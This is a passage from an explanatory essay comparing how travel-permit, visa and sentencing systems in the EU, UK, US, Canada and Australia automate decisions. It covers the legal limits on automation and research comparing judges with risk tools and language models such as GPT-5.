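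The European Union is strictest about hits on risk indicators, which are combinations of traits such as age, nationality and occupation that officials associate with overstaying or crime. National officials may never decide automatically on the basis of such a hit and must assess each person individually. The system must also record which member of staff made the assessment and why. It seems to me sensible to insist on human judgement here, because a risk indicator isn't evidence of anything Hana has done.

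When another member state supplied the data behind a hit, its officials have 60 hours to give an opinion. If they don't reply in time, their opinion is treated as positive. If they give a negative opinion, the responsible country must refuse the application. Anyone refused has a right of appeal, which applicants to the British and American systems lack.

None of this has happened to a real traveller yet, because the launch has been delayed repeatedly from an early target of 2023. In August 2026 it was delayed again, with no new date, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026). The president of the European Commission has since told member states to expect it in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* ("New rules for travel to the European Union coming soon"). In mid-November the official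 website was still not accepting applications, although Poland was planning for a start between April and June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* ("Canadians will have to pay to travel to 30 European countries").

Australia's law is much shorter and more permissive. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to take visa decisions that the law assigns to the minister, and it treats the results as the minister's own decisions. The power covers refusals as well as grants. The only provision that favours the applicant is in the next section, which lets the minister replace certain computer decisions with more favourable ones. The government of the day therefore chooses whether a program ever refuses a visa, and the statute alone does not show which decisions have been automated.

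| System | Who grants | Who refuses | Remedy after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ETA | Software, or an official in referred cases | An official, who must refuse if a suitability requirement is not met | No appeal or administrative review; the traveller can apply for a visit visa |
| Canada: eTA and emergency travel from Ukraine | Software in some cases, otherwise an officer | An officer | Usually court review, if the Federal Court gives permission |
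| Canada: visitor visas, some work permits, spouses and partners | An officer, after software has approved eligibility in routine cases | An officer | Usually court review, if the Federal Court gives permission |
| US ESTA | Software, according to Barrett-Brown | Software, according to Barrett-Brown | No court review; the traveller can apply for a visa and attend an interview |
| EU ETIAS (not yet operating) | Software if no hit remains, otherwise a national official | A national official, who must refuse after certain hits | Appeal |
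| Australia, section 495A | Software or an official | The Act permits either | Depends on the visa; the minister can replace certain computer decisions with more favourable ones |

### When the official has no choice

The third column of the table makes human refusal look like a stronger safeguard than it is. In the British scheme and in parts of the European one, the official has to refuse once a particular fact is on the record. Under Palmiotto's test, a decision is human only if someone has the authority to change the result. An official who faces a valid alert in the Schengen database doesn't have that authority, so whoever entered the alert has effectively made the decision.

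This could happen to Hana even if she had done nothing wrong. Say she lost her passport in Rome last year and reported it to the police, then found it in the lining of her suitcase and forgot about the report. The passport is still in the database, so the official must refuse her, even if everyone involved understands what happened. To travel, she would have to get the entry removed or apply with a new passport.

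Human review can still be useful because databases contain errors and different people share names and dates of birth. A person who compares the record with the application may notice that the match is wrong, and the European central unit does this check. A mistaken grant does not harm the applicant, so it makes sense to spend scarce staff time on possible refusals. It is harder to justify presenting this review as a humane weighing of the individual case when the rules forbid the official to weigh anything.

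In Britain, having a person make the refusal removes a protection. If software refused Hana's ETA, she would have a right to human review, which she could use after seeing the refusal and knowing what to dispute. Because a person refuses her, she doesn't have that right. A person considers her case once either way, but under the present arrangement this happens before she can point out the error, and nobody has to look again. I don't think this makes automated refusal better, since many people would never ask for the review. But it is a reason to give people a way to challenge a human refusal, as the European rules do.

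### The cost of the slow queue

Granting most applications quickly can also make things worse for the remaining applicants. IRCC argues that everyone benefits, because officers have more time for complex files when tools handle the routine ones. That could well be true, but it depends on what managers do with the time saved. If they keep the same number of officers for fewer full reviews, the slow queue should move faster. If they cut staff in proportion, applicants in that queue gain nothing, and the remaining officers spend all day on difficult cases.

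Comparing waiting times and approval rates for equally difficult applications before and after the tools arrived would settle this. The department's account of its tools includes no such comparison. A shorter average wait would not be enough, because the whole improvement could come from routine cases.

ETIAS should answer most applicants within minutes. A traveller with a hit normally gets a decision within 96 hours, but can wait up to 29 days if officials ask for documents and, as a last resort, an interview. The European Union allows 96 hours for the request, ten days for the traveller to reply, 72 hours for the invitation to an interview, ten days for the interview to take place and 48 hours for the decision. A traveller who doesn't attend the interview is refused.

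In Britain, someone who fails to get an ETA and applies for a visit visa instead faces a standard wait of three weeks and a much longer form, with questions about income, parents and the cost of the trip. The visa official has wide discretion, whereas nobody is allowed to consider the traveller's circumstances under the ETA scheme. Barrett-Brown complains that visa decisions often seem subjective and vary from one caseworker to another.

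If officers end up approving most of the Canadian files that the tools don't clear, most of those applicants face only a short delay, though even a few weeks can mean missing a wedding or a funeral.

The burden is heaviest for people who have been refused before, because one refusal makes the next application harder. When British officials assess whether someone is suitable for an ETA, they must consider any earlier refusal as a visitor. ESTA applicants must state whether the United States has ever denied them a visa. In ETIAS, a refused visa or travel permit will by itself produce a hit, and the system keeps the file for up to five years after a refusal. If Europe refuses Hana once, even by mistake, she can expect the slow queue every time she applies during those years, unless someone corrects the record.

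## Does the law allow a machine to take the final decision?

A machine can lawfully refuse someone a visa in many countries if the legislature has authorised it. Prison sentences are harder to automate, mainly because of constitutional rules on judges and fair trials. Very few laws forbid automated decisions outright. Most forbid them by default but allow exceptions, and a government that wants to automate can often get them widened.

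It also matters whether a rule is binding, because a court can quash a decision that breaks a statute, but the person affected may have no remedy if a judge or official ignores guidance.

### Europe's ban and its exception for statutes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if European or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.

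In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU called this a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody complains. Lawyers had disagreed about whether it was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. If a French consulate let software refuse Nasrin's visa and no law allowed this, the refusal would be unlawful even if she never found out that no official had read her file.

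Governments can rarely use the exceptions for contracts and consent. Nasrin has no contract with France, and she can hardly consent freely if she needs the visa. That leaves the exception for statutes, which allows most applicants to get the European travel permit without an official's involvement.

Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for the other two exceptions but requires only "suitable measures" in such a statute. The Court of Justice required the same minimum in all three cases: the person must be able to give their point of view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene. The statute must also require sound statistical methods and steps against errors and discrimination. A law could therefore let a computer refuse Nasrin, but she could then demand that a person look at the refusal.

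Asylum is harder to automate under these rules. A solely automated decision based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Many asylum claims depend on such facts, since refugees are people who fear persecution for reasons like these. The GDPR's preamble adds that solely automated decisions should not concern children. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

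The European Union is now revising Article 22. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposal would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments appear to have dropped that change early on, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Their later compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), mostly clarified the exception for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. That clarification would not affect visas or sentences. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament still had to adopt its own, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

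### When a score is already the decision

The woman known as OQ in the Court of Justice case had applied for a loan. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, supplied negative information about her, and the lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court that heard OQ's case found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision, because the score played "a determining role" in what the bank did. Otherwise people in OQ's position would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed that it had decided nothing.

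This ruling limits what a government can achieve by placing an official at the end of the process. Suppose software puts 1,000 visa applicants in its highest risk band, and officers refuse 970 of them. Nasrin, one of the 970, could argue that the risk band was the real decision. If officers had refused only 400, her argument would be much weaker.

However, the Court of Justice didn't set a percentage. A high refusal rate could also mean that the software correctly picked out the weak applications and that officers then examined each one carefully. To tell the difference, Nasrin's lawyer would need to know how long the officers spent on the files and what they read, and the authority holds that evidence. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how strongly banks depended on the scores. Another court might find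 that visa officers depend less on their software.

SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations. A ministry that both calculates the score and decides the case cannot claim that somebody else holds the explanation, so that part of the reasoning is less relevant there. The point about a determining role seems to apply either way.

National courts have also examined whether human sign-off is more than a formality. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court treated several processes as automated decisions, including calculating fraud scores and closing drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff reviewed the closures, but it did not convince the court that their role was much more than symbolic.

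### Criminal courts have a separate rule

Criminal sentencing in the European Union comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. A defendant therefore couldn't agree to let a computer sentence him in return for a quicker hearing unless a statute provided for it.

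This directive wouldn't stop a parliament from letting a program send people to prison, but other laws probably would. Article 92 of Germany's constitution, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The convention doesn't explicitly require the tribunal's members to be human, but the governments that signed it in 1950 almost certainly assumed they would be.

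The European Court of Human Rights is less strict about minor penalties. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case about a traffic offence, it accepted that officials may punish minor offences if the person can take the matter to a proper court afterwards. A computer that issues small fixed fines could fit into that arrangement, but one that issues prison sentences could not, even if a judge heard the appeals.

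The same court held in *Maaouia v. France* (2000) that the convention's right to a fair trial does not cover decisions on whether to admit foreigners, let them stay or deport them. People facing removal can rely on other rights, such as the right to an effective remedy if they risk torture. But the argument that everyone is entitled to a human judge is weaker in a removal case than in a criminal one, even though removal can have worse consequences than prison.

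### What the AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". One ban covers AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. It isn't clear how far this ban affects sentencing. A score calculated from Terry's earlier convictions is a kind of profile, but the convictions are also verifiable facts about what he did.

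Most of the systems in this field are classed as high-risk, so they are lawful if they meet certain conditions. The high-risk list includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also includes AI that assesses the risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU, and AI that helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. Software that only does administrative work for a court, such as removing names from judgments, isn't on the list. The entry for courts covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, so its drafters apparently didn't expect a system to replace one.

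Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. The public body using the system must give this job to someone with the necessary training and authority. These rules do not require a human to take every decision.

The act comes closest to such a requirement in recital 61 of its preamble, under which AI may support judges but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital makes the legislators' intention clear, but no judge or defendant can enforce a recital on its own.

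The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the governments gave final approval to changes to the act at the end of June. These changes postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including courts and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that the new timetable also affects the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive apply in the meantime.

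Some automated decisions fall outside these duties because, according to another recital, the act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by humans. A computer that grants travel permits after a few database checks may therefore not count as AI under the act, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to its decisions.

### Britain reverses the default

After leaving the European Union, Britain kept a nearly identical version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Before the change, a public authority normally needed a law that specifically required or authorised the automated decision. Now it may automate a decision unless a restriction applies, but it still needs a legal power to take that decision.

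In return, the authority must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The 2025 act made similar changes to the separate data rules for criminal justice.

Two restrictions remain, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that Britain's data-protection regulator updated in March 2026. First, an authority may use sensitive data for automated decisions only in limited circumstances. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, for example, it must also show a substantial public interest. As in the European Union, this restriction mainly protects asylum seekers. Second, organisations may not automate decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the government has approved in advance.

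All these safeguards depend on whether a decision counts as solely automated, which the act defines as having no meaningful human involvement. For involvement to be meaningful, the human must consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result, as in the European guidelines that Palmiotto follows. The ICO also expects the human to understand the system and review the case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checked are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

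On these criteria, some of the Home Office's travel-permit refusals look doubtful. The official who refuses Hana because of her fine for shoplifting has no discretion to overlook it. If a court found that the official was not meaningfully involved, the refusal would be solely automated, and Hana would gain the right to human review that she now lacks.

The Home Office could cite the same draft guidance in its defence. In the ICO's view, a system that merely applies a rule set by a human doesn't take a decision of its own. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. On that view, people made the real decision about Hana when they set the rule on recent convictions, long before she applied.

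If the rules for criminal justice work the same way, Joe's automatic conviction for travelling without a ticket might not count as an automated decision either, because the computer evaluates nothing about him. That would be strange, since the ICO lists fines and penalties as decisions with legal effects. It would also remove the safeguards from the most mechanical decisions, where the person affected has the least chance of reaching a human.

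Ministers could settle some of these arguments without a new act, because the 2025 act lets them make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government bases the human involvement it requires in a decision on the harm the decision could do. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making has four impact levels. Level I covers brief, reversible effects, and level II covers short-term effects that are likely to be reversible. Level III covers lasting effects that are difficult to reverse, and level IV covers permanent, irreversible ones. Software may take the final decision at levels I and II, but a human must take it at levels III and IV.

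A department finds the level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its answers about risk produce a raw score, as a percentage of the maximum. A score up to 25% means level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. The department also gets points for precautions such as testing and consultation. If it earns at least 80% of the points available, the raw score falls by 15%.

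A system for visa refusals with a raw score of 55% would be level III, so an official would have to take the final decision. If the department took enough precautions, the score would fall to about 47%, which is level II, and the official would no longer be necessary. This gives departments a good reason to test their systems. But the precautions only make a wrong refusal less likely, and don't reduce the harm to someone who receives one.

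Presumably, a brief delay to a traveller's permit would be level I or II, and removing someone to a country where they face torture would be level IV. The directive binds federal departments, including the immigration department, but does not apply to sentencing by the courts. It is an internal policy, not a statute, so the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can change it without a vote in Parliament.

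### Loomis and due process in the United States

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from Wisconsin's supreme court. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

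Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate because the company kept the weights secret, and that he hadn't received an individual sentence because the scores described groups of offenders. He also objected that COMPAS had taken his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had been able to check the facts about him that went into the scores. The trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the scores. The court also accepted that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

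However, the court set conditions for future cases. Judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when assessing whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Even then, the score must not be the determining factor, and judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. The report must also include a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including that its weights are secret and that there are doubts about its accuracy for minority offenders.

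A sentence issued by COMPAS alone would therefore be unlawful in Wisconsin. It is much harder to catch a judge who relies on the score too heavily. Judges can cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record in almost every case, so a judge who was swayed by the score can still write an explanation that satisfies the test. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

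Due process doesn't necessarily forbid sentencing by formula. In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that Congress may fix punishments without giving judges any discretion. The death penalty is an exception, because the court requires an individual assessment before imposing it. In other cases, a legislature could lawfully attach a fixed sentence to each set of facts, and a program could look it up. A jury might still have to find some of those facts, as in *Booker*. In the federal courts, a person would also have to hold the office of judge, because the constitution gives judicial power to judges with secure tenure and pay.

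Due process is more likely to bar secrecy and the lack of a hearing. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Years in prison count very heavily under that test, so a program that imposed them for reasons nobody could examine or dispute would probably fail it.

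In immigration cases, the protection depends largely on where the person is. The Supreme Court said in *Knauff v. Shaughnessy* (1950) that, for someone refused entry from abroad, due process means whatever procedure Congress has authorised. Hana therefore has little hope of challenging the decision on constitutional grounds if American software denies her travel permit. A foreigner who lives in the United States and faces deportation is entitled to due process, which normally includes notice and a chance to be heard. That person could therefore challenge a removal order that a program issued without a hearing.

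### Rules written for judges

International bodies have been firmer than most legislatures about keeping human judges, but they cannot bind courts. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. The guidelines, which countries can adapt or ignore, treat AI as an aid to human judges, not a substitute for them.

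Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes access to a human judge. Her report isn't binding, but the right is, because it appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined. If courts accept her reading, a statute that introduced machine judges would violate the treaty. The committee that monitors the covenant has said this right does not cover deportation proceedings, so her argument would help Terry more than someone facing deportation.

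In a 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court set stricter written limits on the use of AI in courts than most Western courts have. The opinion forbids software to decide a case in place of a judge and lets users refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Lower courts are expected to follow the opinion, but it isn't a statute, and the Supreme People's Court can replace it.

In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy in July 2025 that bars the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide what order to make. Judges who break it can face disciplinary action. The policy does not bind courts in other states, and it is unclear whether any court rules of 2026 have extended such a ban nationally.

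### Who could lift the restrictions?

Some laws ban automated judging outright. Article 47 of France's data-protection act forbids courts to use automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of someone's personality as the basis for a decision that involves assessing that person's behaviour. The ban has no exception for consent or for decisions that another law authorises. But parliament could repeal the article by an ordinary vote, subject to European law.

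| Rule | Status | Effect on solely automated decisions | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Banned, with exceptions | The EU or a national legislature can authorise a decision by law, with safeguards |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Binding on member states | Adverse decisions banned unless a law authorises them | The EU or a national legislature, with safeguards |
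| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, but postponed for courts and migration until December 2027 | Allowed if people can oversee the system | The EU legislature |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding | Allowed with safeguards; restricted for sensitive data | Parliament; ministers can define human involvement by regulations |
| Canada's directive | Binding inside the federal government | Allowed at levels I and II only | The Treasury Board |
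| *State v. Loomis* | Binding in Wisconsin | A COMPAS score may not determine the sentence | Wisconsin's supreme court |
| UNESCO guidelines | Guidance | AI should assist judges, not replace them | Each country chooses whether to follow them |
| China's 2022 opinion | Court policy | Software may not decide cases | The Supreme People's Court |

Constitutions are harder to change than anything in the table. Germany can amend most of its constitution only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. In Britain, an ordinary act of Parliament could authorise machine sentencing in domestic law. The courts could declare the act incompatible with the human rights convention, but they could not strike it down.

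## Would a machine decide better or worse than a judge or an officer?

A well-built statistical program can probably predict better than many judges which defendants will miss court dates before trial. That is the best-supported finding in this field, but it concerns only a small part of a judge's work. There is no agreed way to tell whether a prison sentence was the right length or whether an asylum officer believed the right people, so most tests of machines use narrower questions.

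The human record matters as well, because a program that makes mistakes may still be better than people who make more of them.

### Same court, different judge

US immigration judges decide many asylum claims, and the agency that runs their courts says it assigns cases at random. If so, judges in the same court should see a similar mix of strong and weak claims over the years and refuse roughly the same share. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses government records, compares judges who each decided at least 100 asylum cases in the six years to September 2024. In San Francisco, the most lenient judge refused 1.3% of applicants and the strictest refused 91.6%. In New York, refusal rates ranged from 3.2% to 92.6%.

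Luck explains only a little of the 90-point gap between the strictest and most lenient of San Francisco's 50 judges. If they all had the same tendency and each had heard only 100 cases, chance alone would typically put those two about 20 percentage points apart. Some judges now handle specialised lists of cases, which could account for part of the gap. Applicants' nationality matters too, but judges have also differed widely on applicants of the same nationality. In the early 2000s, Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

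These are the extremes, and most applicants get a judge somewhere in between. The gap is much smaller in some courts, such as Hartford, where the three judges refused between 65% and 75% of applicants. TRAC found that differences between judges narrowed for a while when the courts, under pressure from the attorney general, tried to reduce them, so replacing the judges is not the only remedy.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and risk assessment tools, most of it American. Experiments have found that an irrelevant number can pull a judge's decision towards it, and court records suggest that some judges become less willing to grant a request just after granting one. Judges may also consider fewer factors than they claim to. When Dhami and Ayton gave judges invented bail cases, a simple two-factor rule best described how about three-quarters of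 them decided. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. A magistrate may therefore consider only a few facts about Terry, which is also an objection people raise to using a program.

However, inconsistency among judges doesn't show that a machine would do better. A program could be perfectly consistent and still decide badly, for example by refusing every applicant. The San Francisco figures suggest that some of the judges are getting many cases wrong, but they don't show which judges.

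### What it means to be right 65% of the time

Researchers usually report the accuracy of a risk tool as an "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who later reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

One of the systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on covered six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, and found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people gave values from 0.57 to 0.75.

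Suppose 1,000 people are awaiting sentence, 300 of them will reoffend, and the tool is right about 65% of those who will reoffend and 65% of those who won't. That is roughly the accuracy an AUC of 0.7 allows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 195 | 105 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 245 | 455 | 700 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 440 people, of whom only 195 (44%) will reoffend. Suppose everyone flagged got two years in prison and everyone else got a community order. The 245 people who were not going to reoffend would serve a total of 490 years because of a wrong prediction, and 105 of the people given community orders would reoffend.

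The flag does carry information, since 44% of flagged people will reoffend compared with 19% of the others. A probation service with too few staff could sensibly use it to decide whom to see first. But the tool is right about only 650 of the 1,000 people, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 700. A claim that a tool is "65% accurate" or even "95% accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows how common reoffending is.

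If officials required a higher score before the tool flags anyone, fewer people would go to prison by mistake, but more people who will reoffend would go free. A legislature should decide how many wrongful years in prison are worth one prevented crime, because the answer can't be found by collecting better data.

The same tool's flags can also be more reliable for one group of people than for another, even when its error rates are the same for both. Suppose that in another group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend, and the tool is again right about 65% of those who will and 65% of those who won't. It flags 325 people who will reoffend and 175 who won't, so 65% of its flags are correct, compared with 44% in the original group. Adjusting the tool to make its flags equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. No tool can meet both standards of fairness except in unusual circumstances,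 such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Even the count of 300 reoffenders is less reliable than it looks. Studies usually count new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on where the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more, because the court itself records them.

### Why the judge's score is missing

A fair comparison would have a judge assess the same 1,000 people and count the judge's mistakes. Court records don't allow this, for two reasons.

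One difficulty in comparing machines with judges is that researchers see how people behave only if a judge releases them. If a judge keeps Terry in jail until his trial, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Terry might have behaved differently from released men of his age and record, because the judge may have detained him for a reason missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse.

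The other obstacle, known as omitted payoffs, is that judges have aims besides preventing reoffending. Suppose a man blinded his victim but is very unlikely to reoffend, and a judge imprisons him to punish the grave offence. An analyst who scored the judge on reoffending alone would record the decision as a mistake.

Laboratory studies avoid both problems by giving people and a program the same short description and asking them to predict what happened. In the best-known experiment, by Dressel and Farid, untrained volunteers did about as well as COMPAS. But the volunteers learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which is feedback judges don't get. In experiments without it, people did considerably worse. The short descriptions probably helped the volunteers too, since a real court file also contains a lot of information with no bearing on risk.

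Bail decisions offer the best evidence from real courts. In some places, judges may by law consider only whether the defendant will miss court or get arrested again, which is close to what the program is designed to predict.

### Simulating a court without judges

Kleinberg and colleagues published the most influential of these comparisons in 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg's team dealt with the missing outcomes. The courts had assigned bail cases at random to judges, some much more lenient than others. The lenient judges released many people whom a stricter judge would have jailed, so the researchers could see what those people did after release. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, the researchers ran the simulation under a range of assumptions about how risky those defendants were.

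They then estimated what would have happened if their program had chosen whom to release. In the best case, it could have cut crime by 24.7% or the number of people in jail by 41.9%, depending on which goal the court preferred, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, so the first figure doesn't mean that robberies would have fallen by a quarter.

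The study also found that judges released defendants whose estimated risk was 75% almost as often as those whose risk was 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk ones facing serious charges. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Even a program that only imitated the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual habits without their lapses.

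Later research makes the case for replacing judges look weaker. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether letting it make every decision was also an improvement depended on how bad one considers jailing people compared with letting them offend.

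Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges in a small sample of 62 did better than the algorithm, possibly because of which details in the case files they relied on. The better judges were less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which predicted very little. A court that gave every decision to the algorithm would avoid the weaker judges' errors, but it would also lose the better judges' knowledge.

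The choice of program also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs for research, using machine learning, while most courts that use a risk tool have something closer to a points table. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the recommendations of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, with the decisions of judges who worked without it. The judges could release a defendant on a signature or demand a small or large cash bond. The tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions, and more often too harsh. The 2018 result is therefore not evidence for the tools that courts actually have.

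For sentencing, the closest evidence comes from Virginia, where a tool identifies low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. That is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. The estimate assumes, however, that the people judges imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real dangers that the score missed, reoffending would have risen more than estimated.

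These studies give reasonable support to using a program to catch a judge's worst predictions. They give much less support to removing the judge, even from bail decisions, where the judge's task is closest to pure prediction.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

In two experiments, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared large language models with American federal judges who had decided the same invented cases in earlier research.

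In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 federal judges had already decided. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Legally, only the precedent should have mattered, but the judges responded much more to the defendant's character. GPT-4o did the opposite, as had law students in earlier research.

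*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, by Posner and Saran, describes how the researchers then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model identified the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

The other experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a case about a car accident involving more than one state. A French report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* ("OpenAI GPT-5 outperforms federal judges in a legal reasoning experiment"), describes the design. The 61 federal judges in the original study had to decide which state's law applied. Suppose both parties live in Kansas and the crash happened in Nebraska. A court in Wyoming follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place of the accident,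 Nebraska. A court in South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant connection, which the researchers took to be the parties' home state, Kansas. The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

*AI jako soudce* ("AI as judge"), an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini at 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout at 50%. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the same year, so a finding about one model can go out of date within months. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

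Posner and Saran don't conclude that courts should appoint GPT-5. In the 2025 paper, as Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні* ("GPT-5 beats human judges in a legal contest") reports, they argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Posner repeated the comparison with law students in an April 2026 lecture. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

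That argument fits the war-crimes appeal better than the car accident. Judges who go easier on a decent man caught up in a war may be showing mercy, though this could also be called favouritism. In the car-accident case, the judges did not favour the sympathetic party, so mercy cannot explain why they were wrong so often. South Dakota's standard gave them some discretion, which may excuse some of the departures there. But some judges also misapplied Wyoming's rule, which gave them no discretion, so those were simply mistakes. The true gap between the judges and GPT-5 could be smaller, because in a real case the judges would have had help from clerks and the parties' lawyers, and the original experiment may have been in GPT-5's training data.

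Neither experiment is much evidence of how a model would sentence Terry. In both, the question had two possible answers, and the researchers supplied the facts. Terry's judge has to settle disputed facts and then choose a number of months. Sentencing law also makes some sympathetic facts relevant, so a model that followed it to the letter could not dismiss them the way GPT-4o did.

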